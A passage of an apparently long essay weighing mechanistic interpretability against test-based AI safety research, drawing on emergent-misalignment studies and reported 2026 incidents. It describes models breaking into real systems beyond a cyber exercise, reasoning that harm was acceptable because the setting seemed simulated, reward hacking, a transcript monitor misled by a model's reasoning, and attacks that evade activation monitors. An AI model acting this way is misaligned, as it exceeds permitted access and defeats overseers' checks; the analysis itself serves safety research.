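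*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on four openly available models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Steering also returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

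A simple direction in the activations might have been enough to detect or reduce the misalignment, without anyone interpreting it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. The SAE features added a readable description, which suggested that characters in the training text were a cause and gave Vetter and colleagues something to search for. This description still doesn't explain how a persona feature produces a particular answer.

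OpenAI's researchers also found that the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated that a training procedure was causing misalignment before sampled answers did. Such a warning could let a developer stop the training earlier. But developers would also need to know how often the feature gives false alarms. Howe's experiments with induction heads show how a warning can appear for an ability that never develops. A feature for villains might also activate because a developer added more fiction to the training data.

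*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the strongest evidence that a cause of emergent misalignment exists before the misaligned model is trained. The researchers identified a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, and compared their effects with those of random directions. Most earlier studies started from a model that was already misaligned, so they could have found a consequence of the change rather than its cause. However, the researchers knew from earlier behavioural work what kind of change to expect. Nobody had used persona features to predict emergent misalignment before Betley's team observed it.

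### What the 2026 incidents showed in practice

Experiments with planted goals or deliberately bad training data are clean, but safety teams usually face unplanned failures in complicated settings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth case. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models had their safety training but ran without the safeguards that block misuse in Anthropic's products.

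The separate AISI test in which agents misused their internet access also involved Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

There had been some warnings beforehand, mostly from behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the best-aligned it had released, but added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Researchers had also found that features related to concealment and manipulation were active during some of that model's misbehaviour. A careful reader could have inferred that a later model might act recklessly when stuck, but neither the behavioural nor the internal evidence indicated which situation would cause this or how severe it would be.

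Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. More runs of the existing tests would probably not have helped. The first search of Anthropic's records covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That figure is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but it is still far higher than the rate in the records. An average over many situations can hide one in which harm is likely, so a forecast like Jones and colleagues' can go wrong when real use differs from the test.

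Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the model judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly made that judgement about only about 1% of the evidence.

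The most informative experiments changed the transcript and ran the model again from that point. They revealed different conditions behind similar behaviour:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | More doubt in its reasoning, but about as many actions outside the sandbox |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that the system was real | No runs continued by the original route |
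| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the situation was real | It backed off in every run |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a real company | Hardly any change (69% to 67% of runs engaged the target) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | 23% of runs engaged the target |

Evidence about whether Opus 4.7 had permission changed its behaviour, but evidence about whether its target was real did not, because the model was already treating the target as real and acting as if it had permission. The researchers found this by changing the text the model was given, without looking at activations. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a model's own recent actions can lead it to continue despite an instruction, but it does not show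 which parts of the network are responsible.

Internal methods contributed less. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that something was real. That could mean the model's written reasoning did not match its internal state. But such descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own. It trusted the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

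More information about a model's thinking can make a monitor worse if the monitor accepts it at face value. One of Anthropic's monitors, another model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 had concluded in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor had accepted that conclusion.

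Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training, but it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. Some evidence comes from a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring. In a simulation of another company's security incident, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

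If this suspicion is right, the incidents fit the exception in Hägele and colleagues' forecast better than the forecast itself, because the errors were consistent and of a kind that badly specified training could produce. Mythos 5 kept working towards its assigned goal through more than 1,800 actions, and it took harmful steps in most runs of the simulated version. It had no goal beyond the exercise, so it was not pursuing a secret plan.

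The training records may have contained an earlier sign. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it looked for this pattern only afterwards. It has since added the failed scenario to its standard tests and expects other gaps to remain.

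## The arguments for relying on one style

Neither safety tests nor studies of internals predicted the 2026 hacking incidents, so the incidents do not show which kind of research deserves more trust. Researchers who favour one style usually give more general reasons. Some say that only knowledge of mechanisms can justify predictions about new conditions, or that tests cannot reveal what a model has learned. Others say that large models are too complex to explain from their parts, or that any explanation will come too late.

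### Extrapolating to new conditions

The best-known argument for mechanistic work has three premises:

1. Safety depends on how models behave in conditions that nobody has observed.
2. A fitted law gives reason to expect a result only in conditions like those in which researchers fitted it.
3. A mechanism shows which conditions matter, so researchers can tell whether a result will hold in new ones.

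If all three are true, only knowledge of mechanisms can support the predictions that matter most for safety, which are about what the next, larger model will be able to do and how an existing model will act in rare or new situations.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, support the case for theory with the history of the steam engine. Early builders worked mostly by trial and error, and fatal accidents followed as they raised pressures and temperatures. The British and French governments investigated, and engineers eventually needed thermodynamics to keep the engines safe. The researchers expect advanced AI to create unfamiliar conditions in the same way. But the accidents came before the theory, so the example is stronger evidence that theory improves safety than that it will be ready before accidents happen.

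Safety depends only partly on how a model behaves in conditions nobody has observed. Much of a chatbot's work is routine, and a measured failure rate is enough to predict how well it will do that work. Unobserved conditions matter more in the worst cases. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real systems in a kind of situation that the company had never tested.

The claim about fitted laws is also too strong. OpenAI extended a loss curve across a factor of 10,000 in compute without knowing what happened inside the models. Supporters of mechanistic science can reply that Kaplan's team had equally smooth trends over an even wider range and still recommended the wrong model sizes. A good fit doesn't show whether a curve will hold. A record of successful forecasts is better evidence, but that record is much stronger for loss than for abilities. In one study, only 39% of the tasks followed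 a predictable curve.

The premise about mechanisms has the most serious problem, because a circuit is also a local finding. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how far circuits carry over within a single model. In one task, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. The researchers found a separate circuit for each version of a task and tried it on other versions. They measured its faithfulness by

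(C − E) / (M − E)

where each letter is the lead of the right answer's score over a wrong one's. M is the lead in the full model, C is the lead when only the circuit works normally, and E is the lead when no part does. With M = 5, C = 4 and E = 1, faithfulness is 0.75.

In one 7-billion-parameter model, a circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of task versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Most of the pairs (101) came from the box task, so the totals may not apply to other tasks. In all nine pairs where models continued a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, each version's circuit worked on the other.

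High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is a single mechanism, either. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. The circuit found using only addition scored −0.17 on box questions, and the circuit found using only box questions scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's links were in one or both of these circuits, so it seems to have combined two mechanisms. A researcher who assumed that all the examples used the same mechanism would not have noticed.

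Applying a finding to another model is even harder. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. The two circuits might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit in the same layers, connect to similar parts, or occupy a similar region of the weights. Trott followed previous-token heads through nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia language model. The heads typically formed after about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly they attended to the previous token. Their location varied more, so a researcher could predict roughly when such a head would form in another Pythia model, but not exactly where. That prediction would rest on a curve fitted to many models, as predictions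 from scaling laws do.

A defender of mechanisms can reply that the reason a circuit forms should apply to other models even if its exact parts do not. Any model that predicts text benefits from detecting repetition, so other language models should learn some form of induction. More broadly, Simon and colleagues describe how networks trained on different data, even images instead of text, represent their inputs in similar ways, and become more alike as they improve. However, how similar they look depends heavily on the measure used.

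The online essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* compares assumptions that research can make about future AI systems. (The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which AI abilities advance so fast that existing safety methods stop working.) Research that assumes these systems will resemble the language models of 2023 is easy to do but may soon be outdated. Research that assumes only that they will be agents would stay relevant but has made little progress. The essay recommends assuming that they will be neural networks and looking for general principles of how such networks learn.

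For example, according to the quantization model, networks learn the most useful skills first. If this is right, and if a small set of skills could produce general intelligence, networks would learn those skills early in training, and a sudden leap late in training would be unlikely. Safety teams want predictions like this, but this one is only as reliable as the quantization model, for which the evidence is mixed. A commenter also objected that advanced AI might design successors that are not trained networks.

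### Predicting complex systems from above

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reach nearly the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions among its parts. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but people can only work with an explanation perhaps a kilobyte long, a billion times smaller. An explanation that short has to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott say AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as scientists who study other complex systems do. Their argument mainly concerns how an existing model will act in rare or new situations.

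Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying the inside of models through representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, much as a steering vector does. They object to tracing behaviour through neurons and circuits, and call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, an image that is supposed to highlight what a classifier based its decision on. These maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. They also cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until the pattern vanished in a different collection of text. A third example is the Chinchilla circuit, which took months to find and explained only part of the behaviour. The modular addition circuit shows that their verdict is too sweeping,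 but it had no direct use in making a large model safer.

The argument about compression applies even more strongly to averages. If a model behaves badly in one situation in 10,000, a score of 99.99% doesn't show which one. A short explanation of what triggers the bad behaviour might identify it without covering the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that the unexplained part may contain another trigger. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Hinton's point is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are useless.

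*The limited upside of interpretability*, another online essay, makes the more extreme claim that advanced AI will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out what it will do without running it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between, but ecosystems often have no such shortcut, which makes it hard to foresee the effects of an invasive species. If an AI agent is like an ecosystem, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in the environment where people will use it.

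Commenters replied that this argument would also rule out predictions that work. Nobody can predict everything a person will do, but knowing the person's goals and habits still helps. Someone who knew roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works could predict that it would win without predicting its moves. Safety researchers often need only a coarse answer of this kind, such as whether a model is checking for signs of a test. Running a dangerous system to find out may also cause the harm they want to prevent. The essay accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions, though only about a limited range of questions. If running a system were the only way to predict it, trend lines would fail too.

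### The weather analogy

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. But traditional forecasts use equations of fluid flow rather than trend lines, and physicists derived those equations from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The comparison therefore seems to favour something like learning mechanics.

Recent weather models weaken this reply, because they learn from past weather without being given the equations. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of them with a traditional ensemble forecast of heat over land in 2022. The ensemble runs a physical model many times from slightly different starting points. A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than any at the same place, month and hour from 1979 to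 2017. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned models. The learned models also gave better probabilities for records.

A model that learned from data can thus predict events beyond the local record, which is evidence against the claim that fitted relations work only where researchers fitted them. But physical models contributed to this result by helping to produce both the estimate of current weather that the learned models started from and the reconstructions of past weather they were trained on. A simple statistical correction also cut the physical ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, though the corrected forecast still did worse overall than the learned models.

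Even the ranking of physical and learned weather models depends on how their forecasts are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts instead of ensembles. The physical model tended to do best when the scoring counted only records that occurred, while learned models generally did better when false alarms counted too. Scoring only the records that occurred rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they judged forecasts of dangerous AI abilities only by the abilities that appeared.

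*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that two learned models in operational use outperformed a physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the world as a whole. But weather is a favourable case for learning from data, because the models have decades of global records and the laws of physics don't change between forecasts. Forecasters of AI abilities have a few dozen leading models to learn from, and companies keep changing their training methods.

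### What tests leave open

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' main argument is that test results cannot determine what a model has learned:

1. Many different solutions can do equally well in training and in tests.
2. Some of them behave differently in other situations.
3. The difference comes from the algorithms inside the models, so researchers have to study those to know which solution they have.

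Suppose that, in an office assistant's training and tests, every request from the manager carries a digital signature. One model learns to obey the manager, and another learns to obey signed messages. Both pass the tests, but only the second obeys a stranger who copies the signature. The argument therefore bears on whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in new situations.

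A tester who thought of this difference could try a copied signature without looking inside the model. More varied tests can rule out more unwanted solutions, but the tester has to think of each difference first, and a model that recognises tests could pass them all. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing for deception by talking to the model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

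Training might even favour the wrong solution because it is simpler. In singular learning theory, a simple solution can be favoured over a more accurate, complex one when data are limited. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the complex solution could be the behaviour developers want, with its exceptions and moral distinctions, and the simple one a shortcut. Training could then produce the shortcut even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly. This argument shows only that the problem is possible. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which ordinary training resembles in some experiments, and nobody has measured how complex good behaviour is in a real model.

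The difficulty with the argument's last step is that internal evidence can leave the answer open too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". There are several ways to compute this function, including:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed the function perfectly by themselves. On average, each could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logical steps, all consistent with its activations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly under intervention. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from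 circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

One response is that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't matter if other explanations also work. That may be enough for an engineer, but a safety team has a problem if two explanations fit every experiment so far and predict different behaviour in a new situation. Large models might allow fewer explanations because they have to fit many abilities into the same network. In the small networks, learning up to four functions at once did reduce the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

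A stronger reply is that experiments on a model's internals can still rule out explanations that its outputs alone cannot. For example, researchers ruled out a memorised link from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku by swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones, though other explanations remained possible.

Monitoring a model's internals is harder, because many patterns of activation can produce the same behaviour. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made language models give harmful answers while the models' activations looked harmless. The inputs evaded probes, SAEs and other internal monitors almost every time, and still produced harmful answers in more than 90% of attempts. When defenders retrained the monitor after each attack, the attackers found a new way round it more than 70 times.

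These attackers deliberately searched for ways to fool the monitor. The results do not show that a model that misbehaves by accident, without an attacker's help, would have activations that look harmless. However, developers could create a similar pressure by training a model until a monitor stops flagging it. They can reduce that risk by not using the monitor in training.

### Whether understanding can come in time

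Amodei's case for mechanistic research depends on timing. In April 2025 he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such AI would be central to the economy and national security, so he considered it unacceptable for people to have no idea how it worked. He also bet that interpretability could become a reliable scan for problems in advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. Because powerful AI could arrive before then, he argued that companies and governments should put more effort into interpretability. He added that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability.

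The scan would help show whether a model's good behaviour in tests reflects how it acts elsewhere. The deadline in this argument depends on when a dangerous ability will arrive, so the case for studying mechanisms starts from a forecast about abilities, which is phenomenological work.

A two-year lead would not be enough on Amodei's own dates, since the scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the earliest date he gives for powerful AI. Amodei replies that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance helps people find more of a model's problems. Anthropic also set an earlier goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

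One could also argue that people don't need to understand a system before they rely on it. Patients trust surgeons without knowing how a surgeon's brain works, because hospitals test surgeons, supervise them and keep records. Similar controls help with AI, but copies of one model might do the work of millions of people, so a flaw that testing missed could cause harm in many places at once.

Critics think the research is too slow to meet the deadline. *The limited upside of interpretability* compares it to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons that, in the essay's view, failed. Commenters replied that networks are far easier to study than brains, because researchers can observe every part and repeat any experiment on an exact copy. Still, in 2025 Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because progress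 was disappointing. Hendrycks and Hiscott would move resources to other safety research.

By October 2026 the results were mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that all the company's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. This shows that the methods had become useful enough for routine work, but not that they could find most problems. Anthropic considered its internal evidence about that summer's hacking incidents inconclusive. The roadmap also says that Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, Amodei's forecast for powerful AI will have been roughly right, and the reliable scan will probably not be ready by then.

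With automation, AI might also work out how networks function before people do. Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to keep working on theory anyway: it is already useful, AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory without expert humans, and people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI. The second reason looks weaker if AI can soon replace whole research teams. The third is stronger, because the first systems able to explain a network might be the ones whose honesty is in doubt, and people would need some way to check their explanations.

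Checking a proposed circuit can be much quicker than finding one, because a researcher only has to change the named parts and see whether the model responds as predicted. But Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong explanation could pass many such checks. After the AI had committed to an explanation, people would have to choose new experiments that could prove it wrong, and they would need to know enough about networks to do that.
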